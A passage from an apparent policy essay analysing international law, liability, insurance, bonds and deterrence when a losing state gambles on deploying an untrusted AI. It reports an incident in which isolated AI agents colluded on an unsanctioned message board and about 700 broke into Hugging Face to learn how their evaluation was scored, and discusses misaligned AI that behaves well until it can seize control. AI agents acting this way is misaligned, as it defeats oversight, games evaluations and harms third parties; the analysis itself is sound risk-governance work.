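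The plea probably fails because the gamble endangers the essential interests of others. The survival of C's people and the survival of humanity are essential interests if anything is. A could argue that the gamble will have impaired no interest if the AI proves loyal, but then legality would depend on luck, and A's leader couldn't know beforehand whether the gamble was lawful. The commentary also weighs against this argument, since it requires A's interest to outweigh all other considerations on a reasonable assessment. If the gamble has a 10% chance of saving ten million people, expected deaths outweigh expected rescues once the risk of extinction exceeds one in 8,200. Below that risk, A would at least have an argument.

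A's plea of necessity could still fail because of the obligation A had broken. The International Law Commission explained that Article 25 isn't meant to reopen questions already settled by the rules on the use of force, war and neutrality, which allow for military necessity where their drafters thought it should count. If the rules protecting C's neutrality make no exception for a losing side, A can't add one by pleading necessity. Under Article 26, no plea excuses a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside, such as the ban on genocide. Bedjaoui thought most humanitarian rules had this status, but the Court left the point undecided.

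The bar on states that contributed to their own peril would exclude many desperate leaders. The contribution has to be substantial, but Hungary's consisted only of signing the treaty, asking to slow the work down, then asking to speed it up, and then abandoning it. If A starts a war and then loses it, its contribution is far larger. If B attacked without provocation, A could still satisfy this condition, though C might ask whether A had since turned down reasonable peace terms.

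Tribunals don't always apply these conditions consistently. Argentina pleaded necessity after its economic collapse in 2001, and one investment tribunal rejected the plea while another accepted that a state of necessity had lasted more than a year. But those cases were about gas companies' losses, and no tribunal has excused a state for putting another country's whole population at risk of death. Even if A's plea succeeded, Article 27 would leave open whether A owed C compensation.

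### Self-defence and countries outside the war

If B attacked first, A could rely on self-defence, which doesn't require it to meet the conditions in Article 25. An aggressor can't claim self-defence. As Shahabuddeen observed, an act of aggression remains unlawful even if the aggressor uses antiquated rifles and otherwise obeys the laws of war.

Self-defence clearly justifies force against B, and it may also excuse some of the other breaches that come with fighting. Federica Paddeu, in *Self-Defence as a Circumstance Precluding Wrongfulness*, explains that Article 21 excuses these other breaches. If A bombs B's ports in lawful self-defence, for example, it may also break a trade treaty with B, and Article 21 excuses that breach because it is a side effect of lawful force. Paddeu notes that scholars have rarely discussed this use of self-defence and that some consider the article useless.

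Her account covers obligations between the states in the conflict, and C isn't one of them. In its commentary, the Commission acknowledges that self-defence may affect third states in certain circumstances, quotes the 1996 passage on neutrality and leaves the matter open. A could therefore argue that lawful self-defence against B also excuses unintended harm to C.

State practice gives some support to a modest version of this argument. During the Falklands War, Britain declared an exclusion zone around the islands and warned that it would treat any ship found there without permission as hostile. Neutral ships lost the use of some sea but could avoid the danger by sailing around it, whereas C's citizens have nowhere to go. The International Law Commission made clear that self-defence doesn't excuse breaches of humanitarian law even against the attacker, so A would need to explain why C's civilians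 deserve less protection than B's.

Shahabuddeen also pointed out that an act that could lead to the extinction of mankind would necessarily destroy neutral states, and argued that self-defence couldn't justify that. His reasoning doesn't depend on the kind of weapon, so it applies to the gamble on an untrusted AI too, at least if a court accepts that the AI could cause extinction.

### How far the comparison with nuclear weapons goes

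The law of armed conflict covers AI as well as bombs. The International Court of Justice held that it applies to all kinds of weapons, including "those of the future", and none of the states in the case argued that a weapon was exempt because it was new. A catastrophic AI would also share the features that most worried the judges, because nobody could confine its damage to B or to the present generation.

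A's legal position is worse than a nuclear power's in one respect. The Court hesitated partly because many states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades, and both Fleischhauer and Schwebel gave weight to that practice. States have no comparable history of openly relying on AI systems that nobody can vouch for.

The comparison is much weaker when it comes to proof. Every nuclear explosion near the ground does visible harm, while a loyal AI might win A's war without hurting anyone in C. Shahabuddeen could treat the destructive power of nuclear weapons as "a finding of fact", citing a 1978 General Assembly declaration, adopted by consensus, that existing nuclear arsenals were more than enough to destroy all life on Earth. The nearest equivalent for AI is the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised only a potential for serious, even catastrophic,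 harm. Far fewer governments backed it than the 1978 declaration. Shahabuddeen declined to extend his argument to biological and chemical weapons because nobody had given the Court enough evidence of how states regarded them, and C would face the same difficulty with AI.

C could reply that he didn't require proof that any particular use would end in extinction. He wrote that "the operative consideration is the risk of annihilation", and thought it absurd to wait and see whether the species survived. But he believed that every use of nuclear weapons carried some such risk, and A would deny that the same is true of its AI. The Court as a whole declined to quantify the risks of escalation, so C's lawyers can't cite its opinion for any limit on q, whether 2% or one in a billion.

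Uncertainty can also count against A. Some states had defended small, "clean" nuclear weapons, but the Court found that none had explained exactly when using them would be justified, or whether their use would escalate into all-out nuclear war. It said it lacked a sufficient basis for deciding whether those states were right. A would be in a similar position if it couldn't explain why its AI would stop at B's border.

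C would have to complain that A had released an AI it couldn't control. C couldn't simply call AI an indiscriminate weapon, because although a nuclear bomb dropped on a city kills soldiers and civilians alike, an obedient AI might pick out military targets more accurately than a frightened gun crew.

The other large difference is intent. In 1917 Germany sank neutral ships deliberately, to frighten neutral sailors. A general who orders a nuclear strike may not want fallout to reach C, but knows that it might. A's leader wants the AI to obey, and a catastrophe would happen only if it disobeyed.

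This probably matters less to the state's responsibility than it seems. Under the Commission's articles, a state is responsible for conduct attributable to it that breaches an obligation. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it. In 1944 American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target and killed 40 people. The United States apologised and paid compensation.

A would find it hard to escape responsibility by arguing instead that a rebellious AI's acts weren't A's own. The Court held in 1986 that general dependence and support weren't enough to make everything the contras did in Nicaragua an American act, even though the United States had armed them. An AI that had escaped A's control might look similar, but the contras were an outside group, while A gave the AI a military role. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its own organs even when they disobey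 orders. If a court regarded the AI as a weapon instead, it could hold A responsible for its leader's decision to release it.

It would be much harder to convict the leader. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a group, which a leader who hoped for an obedient AI wouldn't have. The Los Alamos Study Group, an American disarmament organisation, points to a war crime that states wrote into the Statute of the International Criminal Court two years after the nuclear opinion. The crime is intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause severe, widespread and long-term damage to the environment, clearly out of proportion to the military advantage. A leader who believes the chance of disaster is 2% doesn't know it will happen.

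The rule for states is looser. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if it "may be expected" to kill civilians out of proportion to the military advantage. Statistically, a 2% chance of extinction means 164 million expected deaths, but A's lawyers would argue that nobody expected any deaths because extinction was unlikely.

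## Duties to prevent harm abroad, and who pays when it happens

The duty of prevention is easier to apply to a 2% chance of disaster than rules about the harm an attacker expects to cause. It requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm abroad. A state can break parts of this duty before anyone is harmed, which matters a great deal when the harm might be extinction.

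### From a smelter to the climate

The duty to prevent harm abroad grew out of a dispute over smoke from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and forests. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States complained to Canada, and the two governments took the case to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. Canada paid $428,000 in all, and the tribunal required the smelter to limit its emissions.

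The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of injury. That standard would not help C, because its citizens might be dead before they had such evidence.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, which also wrote the articles on the plea of necessity, adopted separate articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. These cover risk as well as injury, including "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". A state has to assess the danger before it authorises the activity, then notify and consult the countries at risk. But the articles aren't a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused by an activity's "physical consequences". An AI that took over a laboratory in C could do physical harm there, but A's lawyers might argue that this wasn't a physical consequence of running software in A.

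The International Court of Justice has applied the duty to assess risks even when a state claimed an emergency. Costa Rica built a road along its river border with Nicaragua during a dispute over land that Nicaraguan troops had occupied. Costa Rica argued that the emergency excused it from studying the road's environmental effects first. In 2015 the Court found no emergency that justified skipping the study. It held that Costa Rica had broken international law, even though Nicaragua hadn't proved that the road caused it significant harm. The Court imposed no penalty beyond the ruling.

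The Court said much more about prevention in its climate opinion of July 2025. Foster's *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* explains that the duty binds every state, whatever treaties it has joined. A state must "employ all means reasonably available" to prevent the harm, and the standard gets stricter as the harm becomes more likely or more serious. For climate change the Court called the standard "stringent". It also held that activities too small to matter alone can trigger the duty if many of them together create the danger. So if other desperate leaders might take similar risks, A's leader couldn't excuse a small risk of extinction by pointing out how small it was.

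The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, so applying it to AI takes an extra step, though not a very large one, because the Court has recognized similar duties outside environmental law. In 1949 it held Albania responsible for the deaths of British sailors because Albania had not warned their ships about mines in its waters. The phrase about using all reasonable means comes from a 2007 case about Serbia's failure to prevent genocide in Bosnia.

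The genocide case is also a problem for C because the Court held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if a genocide takes place. If the same rule applied to extinction, no one would be left to complain of a breach. C's best legal claim before a disaster is therefore that A didn't study the risk, the narrower claim that succeeded against Costa Rica.

### What reasonable care would require of A

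Foster lists seven things that determine what care a state must take in a particular case. They include laws and officials capable of controlling the activity, an active search for scientific information, existing international standards, a formal risk assessment, and consultation with other states. For AI, this would mean an independent body with the power to refuse deployment, tests by people who don't work for the developer, a written assessment before the decision, restrictions on the system's access to outside networks, and people able to cut it off. A's leader plans to lift most of the approvals that would make these measures possible.

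The leader could plead a lack of time and money. The Court allows for states' different capabilities, but even a poorly placed state must use all the means it has. One of these is to leave the AI unconnected, which takes no time or money.

A's lawyers would reply that this isn't a means "reasonably available" to a country facing destruction. The argument is serious because it lets A raise necessity again without meeting the strict conditions for the plea. But what is reasonable also depends on the danger to everyone else. If ten million people face a massacre, as in the example, it is hard to see how a country taking due care for foreigners could accept a risk of extinction above the break-even point of one in 8,200.

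Consultation is harder to demand, because a warning to C might reach B. The 2001 articles let a state withhold information vital to its national security, as long as it cooperates in good faith and shares what it can. A could tell C which safeguards it had kept without revealing what the AI would attack. A could also argue that the law of war replaces the duty of prevention once fighting starts. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court said that environmental treaties weren't meant to take away a state's right of self-defence, but that a state must consider the environment when judging whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. C could also reply that it isn't at war with A.

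### Precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Many experts think AI might cause human extinction, and nobody can rule it out.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off action against serious or irreversible harm.
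3. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, as well as not to kill them arbitrarily.
4. States must therefore regulate AI now, including the AI that private companies build.

They compare waiting for certainty about AI with waiting for certainty about climate change. In 1991 a spokesman for small island states told climate negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which has said that a state can violate the right to life by neglecting a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The threat doesn't have to come from a person, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to mudslides.

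Human rights law binds states, not companies, so Druzin and colleagues have to apply it to AI developers through the governments that regulate them. That difficulty doesn't arise in A's case, because the state itself is using the AI.

The second step is the weakest. Precaution began in environmental law, and according to the paper's notes, some scholars think it still belongs only there. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had yet recognised it as a general principle of law. It is also unclear whether precaution requires states to act or merely permits them to. If it only permits action, C may restrict AI at home without waiting for proof, but A needn't do anything. The 2025 climate opinion gives this step a little support, since the Court treated precaution as part of reasonable care, though only for the environment.

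The third step has problems too. When somebody complains that the police failed to protect them, the European Court looks for a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. Druzin and colleagues point to broader rulings, including one on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered a threat from rising seas 10 to 15 years away. But most of the Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to act. Courts also disagree about whether states are responsible for harm to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for such harm when it comes from activities under their control, but in 2024 the European Court refused to let six young people in Portugal pursue 32 other countries over their emissions.

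Critics object that AI regulation would sacrifice definite benefits to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply that precaution requires states to choose cost-effective measures, not to show that their benefits exceed their costs. They also point out that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

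Sunstein's more damaging criticism here is that precaution can forbid every option, since doing nothing is often dangerous too. A's citizens also have a right to life, and if B is about to massacre them, A's government has a duty to protect them. The government can't use precaution to choose between a likely massacre and a possible extinction without some way of weighing one against the other. The precautionary argument works much better in peacetime, when a government can test its AI systems and guard them against theft without leaving anyone defenceless.

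### Owing more than you own

Suppose A takes every reasonable precaution and its AI kills a thousand people in C anyway. The duty of prevention concerns conduct, not results, so A has not broken it and may owe C nothing under it. Strict liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it even if they were careful, would fill this gap. States have accepted it for objects that fall from space. In 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. No treaty imposes strict liability for harm caused by AI.

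Even strict liability works poorly on people who can't pay for the harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a haulage company with $1 million in assets carries explosives, and an explosion would do $50 million of damage. With its old brakes, the company has a 1% chance of causing an explosion this year. New brakes would cost $100,000 and cut the chance to 0.1%. They would reduce expected damage by $450,000, so the company ought to buy them. But a court can take no more than the company has, so new brakes would reduce expected liability by only $9,000, and the owners keep the old ones. They would buy new brakes only if the company had more than about $11 million to lose.

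The owners won't choose to insure either. Full cover would cost at least $500,000 and would spare them only a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the law made them insure and the insurer inspected the lorries, new brakes would cut the premium from $500,000 to $50,000, and the owners would buy them. Without inspections, the premium would be the same either way, and new brakes would save the owners nothing. Compulsory insurance therefore makes people more careful only if insurers can tell who is careful.

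Extinction is the extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Even at $1 million per life, the deaths of 8.2 billion people would be a loss of $8.2 quadrillion, roughly 70 times annual world economic output. No state could pay that, and no one would be left to collect it. A payment can deter someone from causing extinction only if it comes due beforehand.

### Charging for a near miss

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for near misses. If an AI causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the damage and for the risk of catastrophe.

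Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If each life is valued at $1 million, the expected loss is $8.2 billion. If the system also has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident that victims could sue over, a court would have to charge the developer $82 billion in damages after that accident for the developer to face the full expected loss beforehand. A few companies could pay that. If the risk of extinction were 2%, the damages would have to be $1.6 quadrillion, which no one could pay.

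American courts would also have to change their practice. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensatory damages will be constitutional. The proposal also depends on near misses occurring, and a misaligned AI that behaved well until it could take control would not cause any.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the idea. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had no part in the cybersecurity evaluation OpenAI was running. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. California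 sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

Ordinary damages for a break-in cover losses such as repairs and lost business. Under Weil's proposal, the court would also have to decide how close these agents came to causing something far worse. One expert might see 700 agents cheating on a test while another sees a rehearsal for a loss of control, and their estimates of the risk could differ by a factor of a million. Even if the court never quantifies that risk, the lawsuit may make OpenAI and its competitors more careful. OpenAI has money and a future to lose, and it does business in California, where state courts can hold it liable.

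A's leader may be ruined and unable to pay compensation, and state immunity would probably prevent C's citizens from suing A in their own courts over the acts of its armed forces. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by hearing claims over Nazi war crimes. Suing a foreign company is also difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, but didn't, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Even this harm to one man's reputation raised difficult questions about which country's courts and laws applied. Tran argues that liability systems which stop at national borders will become less adequate as companies deploy AI across them.

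### Insurance against catastrophe

An insurer can act before a disaster in ways a court can't. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can inspect a developer, charge more for risky conduct, refuse to cover it, and pay for safety research. But insurance also makes the developer less careful by covering some of its losses, so whether it reduces risk overall depends on which effect is stronger. Critics have documented insurers that charged too little in order to win customers, or rewarded box-ticking.

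Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks compulsory insurance could reduce harm if governments limited it to catastrophic risks from a few major developers. Companies already have some reason to avoid faults in their products, because customers can leave, but victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers. The insurer would be specialised and ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together. Trout would forbid developers to meet the requirement through a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it covers. A mutual seems better because each developer would pay for the others' accidents and so would want to know what they were doing.

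Even a good insurer can do only so much. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse" while society relies on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own systems. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence for a future lawsuit against it. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work beforehand.

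None of these schemes would be much use against A. At $1 million a life, a fair premium for a 2% risk of extinction is $164 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. Insurers also commonly refuse to cover war. The American scheme for nuclear power is often held up as a model. It requires reactor operators to carry insurance and to share the cost of any accident that exceeds it, but it excludes claims that arise from an act of war. A government could also exempt itself from any insurance requirement it imposed on its companies.

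### A bond posted before deployment

Tan proposes that a developer deposit a large bond with an independent custodian before deploying a powerful AI, and forfeit the money if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. In Tan's model of a race, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy because both sides share it, but the bond still affects that decision because only the side that deploys loses it.

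With the earlier numbers, an 80% chance that the AI is safe, a deployment cost of 1 and a loss of 100 to each side from catastrophe, the bond changes the race as follows:

| Bond, lost if the AI proves unsafe | Lowest prize worth deploying for |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.25 |
| 20 | 6.25 |
| 100 | 26.25 |
| 200 | 51.25 |

A planner who counted both sides' losses would also deploy only for a prize above 51.25, so the right bond is 200, twice the loss each side would suffer. Tan calls this the double liability rule.

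In the formula, the deployer loses the bond only in the 20% of cases where the AI is unsafe, but under the proposal an uncertified deployer always loses it. If forfeiting the bond is certain, a bond of 40 has the same effect as the 200 in the table. Twice one country's loss covers only the two rivals, though, so the bond should be larger if other countries would also be harmed. If all 193 members of the United Nations would lose equally, it should be 193 times one country's loss, or about 39 times if forfeiture is certain.

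Tan concedes that no company or state could post a bond on the scale of global ruin, and recommends bonds mainly for disasters that people would survive. A smaller bond would still discourage some deployments. Tan also concedes that a leader might think total dominance is worth losing the bond. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize would reduce that temptation, but in this example the share would have to be about 49%.

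It is hard to see who could make a state at war post a bond. A's leader controls its treasury and probably its courts. The Security Council could demand a deposit, but any permanent member could veto the demand, and A or one of its allies might be a permanent member. States could agree in peacetime to leave money with a neutral bank, but a government that expected to need the gamble one day would be the least likely to sign.

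Other countries may already hold some of A's money, and if they froze it, a promise to return it could work like a bond. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but Russia kept fighting. The money in a national bond also belongs to the country and not to its leader, who may not care what happens to the treasury after their own execution.

### Who paid for Kuwait's oil wells

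The largest recent scheme for making a defeated state pay followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. As Iraqi troops retreated in early 1991, they set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which burned for months and spread smoke across the region. That April the Security Council declared Iraq liable for any direct loss or damage from the invasion, including environmental damage, and set up a commission to handle the claims. Claimants asked for about $350 billion, and the commission awarded $52.4 billion.

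Only part of that was for the fires. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company for oil and sales it had lost through damage to its oilfields. Awards for environmental damage came to about $5.3 billion, some of which went to countries outside the fighting, including Iran and Jordan. Foreign workers who had fled Kuwait were also compensated. Outsiders like C can therefore recover some compensation if they survive.

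The threat of liability did not stop Iraqi troops from setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. In October 1990, months before the fires, the Security Council had reminded Iraq that it would be liable for losses in Kuwait and in third states. President George H. W. Bush had separately warned Saddam Hussein against destroying the oilfields. Saddam may not have expected to pay, or may not have cared.

Saddam didn't pay the compensation himself. The money came out of Iraq's oil revenues, at first at a rate of 30%, and Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, when Saddam had been out of power for almost 19 years and dead for 15. Iraqis who were children during the invasion, or not yet born, had paid for much of it. The same would happen in A if its AI did limited damage abroad, so a bill meant to protect one group of outsiders would fall largely on another, A's own civilians.

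The scheme also depended on conditions that might not hold for A. Iraq was plainly the aggressor, it had lost the war, it had oil to sell, and no permanent member of the Security Council used its veto to protect it.

### American bills and the Manchester Compact

As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law that made AI developers liable for catastrophes. On 19 November, three members of Congress published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement doesn't mention suits by victims, but according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the draft would make developers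 liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has written a model bill for American states under which victims of a catastrophe wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or an absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury, and would void contracts that shift a developer's liability onto somebody else.

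The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act would fit the Hugging Face case well, because the agents there did something unintended to a third party. Its effect on a desperate government would be indirect. A company that expected to pay for its models' actions might test them better and guard them more closely, so A's leader would have fewer dangerous systems to steal. It isn't clear whether the company would still be liable for what a stolen model did in someone else's war.

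If the desperate government were American, the Act would offer outsiders even less. American law already bars claims against the federal government over its forces' combat activities in wartime. The government that wanted to use a dangerous model would also hold the emergency power to stop it, unless Congress gave that power to officials the president couldn't overrule.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 can't make binding law, and A might not be a member. The compact may also exclude military use, as the European Union's AI Act does, and the Council of Europe's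 AI convention doesn't cover national defence.

If the compact did cover military use and most states signed it, it could matter even without penalties. International standards help determine what reasonable care requires, so C could cite the compact as evidence that A's leader had fallen short, even if A had never signed. A leader who expected to die before any hearing would have little reason to worry about this. But the general who had to connect the AI might worry, expecting to survive the defeat, keep a pension and face questions afterwards.

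## What those put at risk may do to stop the gamble

Outsiders can try to give the leader something to lose, which a general who expects to survive the defeat already has. C could offer A's leader a safe way out of the war. It could also attack the AI before anyone connects it, or work in peacetime for an agreement that keeps such systems away from desperate governments.

### Paying the leader to decline

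In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people who suffer from an externality can sometimes pay to stop it. The factory owner in the earlier example gained $1 million a year from output whose smoke did $3 million of damage. If the neighbours offer $2 million a year for cleaner air, both sides come out $1 million ahead. If the neighbours already had a legal right to clean air, the owner would have to pay them at least $3 million for permission to pollute, which is more than the owner gains from the output. The smoke stops in both cases, and the law affects only who pays, as long as everyone can bargain easily and trust the deal.

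The gamble looks ideal for such a deal because outsiders have much more at stake than the leader does. If each life is valued at $1 million, a 2% risk of extinction is an expected loss of $6.8 trillion for Americans alone. A villa and bodyguards for the leader would cost a tiny fraction of that.

Exile, an amnesty or milder peace terms would raise d, the value of defeat. With a 10% chance of victory, a selfish leader who expects to be hanged (d = 0.05) accepts any risk. If a safe exit raises d to 0.5, the same leader accepts a risk of at most 10%.

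But a leader with that limit would still accept a 9% chance of killing everyone. Rearranging the rule shows that, if catastrophe is again worth 0, the leader declines only if the exit is good enough to make d at least p/(p + q), where p is the chance of victory and q the chance of catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe, as the leader sees it | Value of defeat needed, 10% chance of victory | Value of defeat needed, 50% chance of victory |
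| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.998 |

A leader who thinks the AI carries only a 1% risk of disaster will accept an exit only if it is nearly as good as winning the war. Those put at risk therefore also have to persuade the leader that the AI is dangerous, and evidence of the danger may be worth more than the offer of a comfortable exile. The better the AI is at winning, the harder it is to buy the leader off. Leaders who care even slightly about strangers will accept a smaller offer, since they would refuse the larger risks anyway.

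Governments have made deals like this before. In 1994 the United States flew Raoul Cédras, Haiti's military ruler, to exile in Panama and agreed to rent his houses. He had agreed to step down only when American troops were already on their way, so the rent wasn't the only reason he left.

### Why the deal might fail

Victims of A's leader may find an amnesty intolerable, and the law partly supports them. Members of the International Criminal Court must surrender suspects at its request, and the UN Security Council can suspend a case for only 12 months at a time. If an amnesty removed a 2% risk of extinction, letting one guilty person go free would be a small harm by comparison. The bigger worry is that offering leaders safe exits weakens whatever deterrence the threat of trial provides.

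Others might acquire a dangerous AI to be paid for not using it. Under a UN carbon-trading scheme, chemical plants earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as a by-product. The credits were so valuable that some plants seem to have made more of the gas just to destroy it. C could reduce this incentive by supporting safe exits for any leader who ends a losing war early, whether or not that leader has an AI. That would reward surrender instead of threats, though it would also make starting a war slightly less dangerous for the person who starts it.

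The leader also has to believe the promise. Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, when he was already under international indictment. In 2006 Nigeria gave him up at the request of Liberia's new government, and he is serving a 50-year sentence in Britain. Handing Taylor over was good for his victims, but it made the next offer of asylum harder to believe. An offer would be more believable from a host with a record of keeping such promises, such as Saudi Arabia, which sheltered the former Ugandan dictator Idi Amin until he died in 2003.

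C has reason to distrust the leader too, because the leader could hand over a computer and keep a copy of the model. Exile helps, since an exiled leader can't order the army to connect the model to anything. The people left in charge might still use the AI, but if they didn't start the war, they have a better chance than the leader of settling it.

Nearly 200 countries would benefit from the deal, but each would prefer that another country arrange it. This matters little if the deal only requires a villa, because one rich country would gain enough to pay for it alone. It matters more if the host has to endure years of criticism for sheltering a war criminal. Only B can offer milder peace terms, but C can press B to drop its demand for unconditional surrender and remind B that its own people would also die in a catastrophe.

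If B is the aggressor, C may lawfully help A defend itself if A asks, and it could make that help conditional on the AI staying disconnected. This is a better offer than exile because it would protect A's people as well as its leader, but it would also bring C into the war.

### Whether C may strike first

If a stranger loads one bullet into a 50-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and points the gun at your head, you may surely break the stranger's arm, even though the gun probably won't fire. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that a pedestrian may even kill a careful driver in self-defence when the driver's well-kept car suddenly swerves towards them, because the driver chose an activity that carried a small risk to others. A's leader knowingly exposes everyone to a 2% risk, and so has a much weaker claim than the driver to be left alone.

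The leader probably won't be in the data centre, so a missile would instead kill technicians, guards and people living nearby, most of whom never chose the gamble. Comparing expected deaths seems to justify killing them even when the risk is tiny. If a strike would kill 500 people and was sure to prevent the gamble, it would save as many lives in expectation as it took at a risk of extinction of only one in 16 million. That standard would allow C to bomb half the AI companies in the world, and other countries to bomb C's.

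After the attacks of September 2001, American vice-president Dick Cheney reportedly argued that if there was a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that didn't exist. Anyone who justifies an attack by multiplying a small risk by an enormous loss has to weigh the risks of attacking in the same way, including a wider war and the chance that the intelligence is wrong.

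Attacking can also make the gamble more likely. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A's leader will use the AI if C does nothing, and a 60% chance that a strike would destroy it. If the strike fails, the leader uses the AI before C can strike again. The strike then raises the chance of the gamble from 30% to 40%. In general, a strike helps only if it is less likely to fail than the leader is to gamble without it. C therefore needs to be fairly sure of the leader's intentions, and by then it may have only hours to act.

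Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 may have had this kind of effect. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued, using Iraqi sources, that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme. But we can't know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact.

### The legal limits on force

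The UN Charter bans force between states, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force against a threat to the peace, and states can defend themselves "if an armed attack occurs". The Council could act before A's AI had hurt anyone, but it would need nine of its 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

Self-defence fits awkwardly here, because A hasn't attacked C and doesn't plan to. Many lawyers accept that a state needn't wait to be attacked, and they usually cite the *Caroline* case. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state Daniel Webster replied that self-defence had to answer a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", with force no greater than the need.

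A 2% chance that an AI will turn on humanity some time after its release doesn't obviously meet this test. Some governments and lawyers think imminence should include the last good opportunity to prevent an attack. That reading suits AI well, since a misaligned system might leave no later opportunity. But it still requires a coming attack, and A's lawyers would say there almost certainly isn't one. In 1981 Israel argued that it couldn't wait until Iraq had a bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned its raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. The plea of necessity wouldn't help C either, because it can't excuse aggression.

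C has a much stronger case for using force if A started the war. B may then ask other states to help defend it, and C may attack A's military targets at B's request, including an AI that runs A's drones. C wouldn't have to prove that the AI was misaligned.

Short of force, C could use countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take to make another state meet its obligations. If A had broken its duty to C by not studying the AI's risks, C might freeze A's money or perhaps lock up the AI with a cyber operation that breaks nothing. C would have to be careful about damage, because the Tallinn Manual, an unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, regards Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a use of force.

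### Threatening sabotage

Powerful states may not worry much about these limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that such states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that ignored its rivals' warnings would face covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres.

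In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already carry out this threat. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and most AI companies have poor security. They also think rivals would have time to act, because most projections say it would take months or years to get from fully automated AI research to superintelligence.

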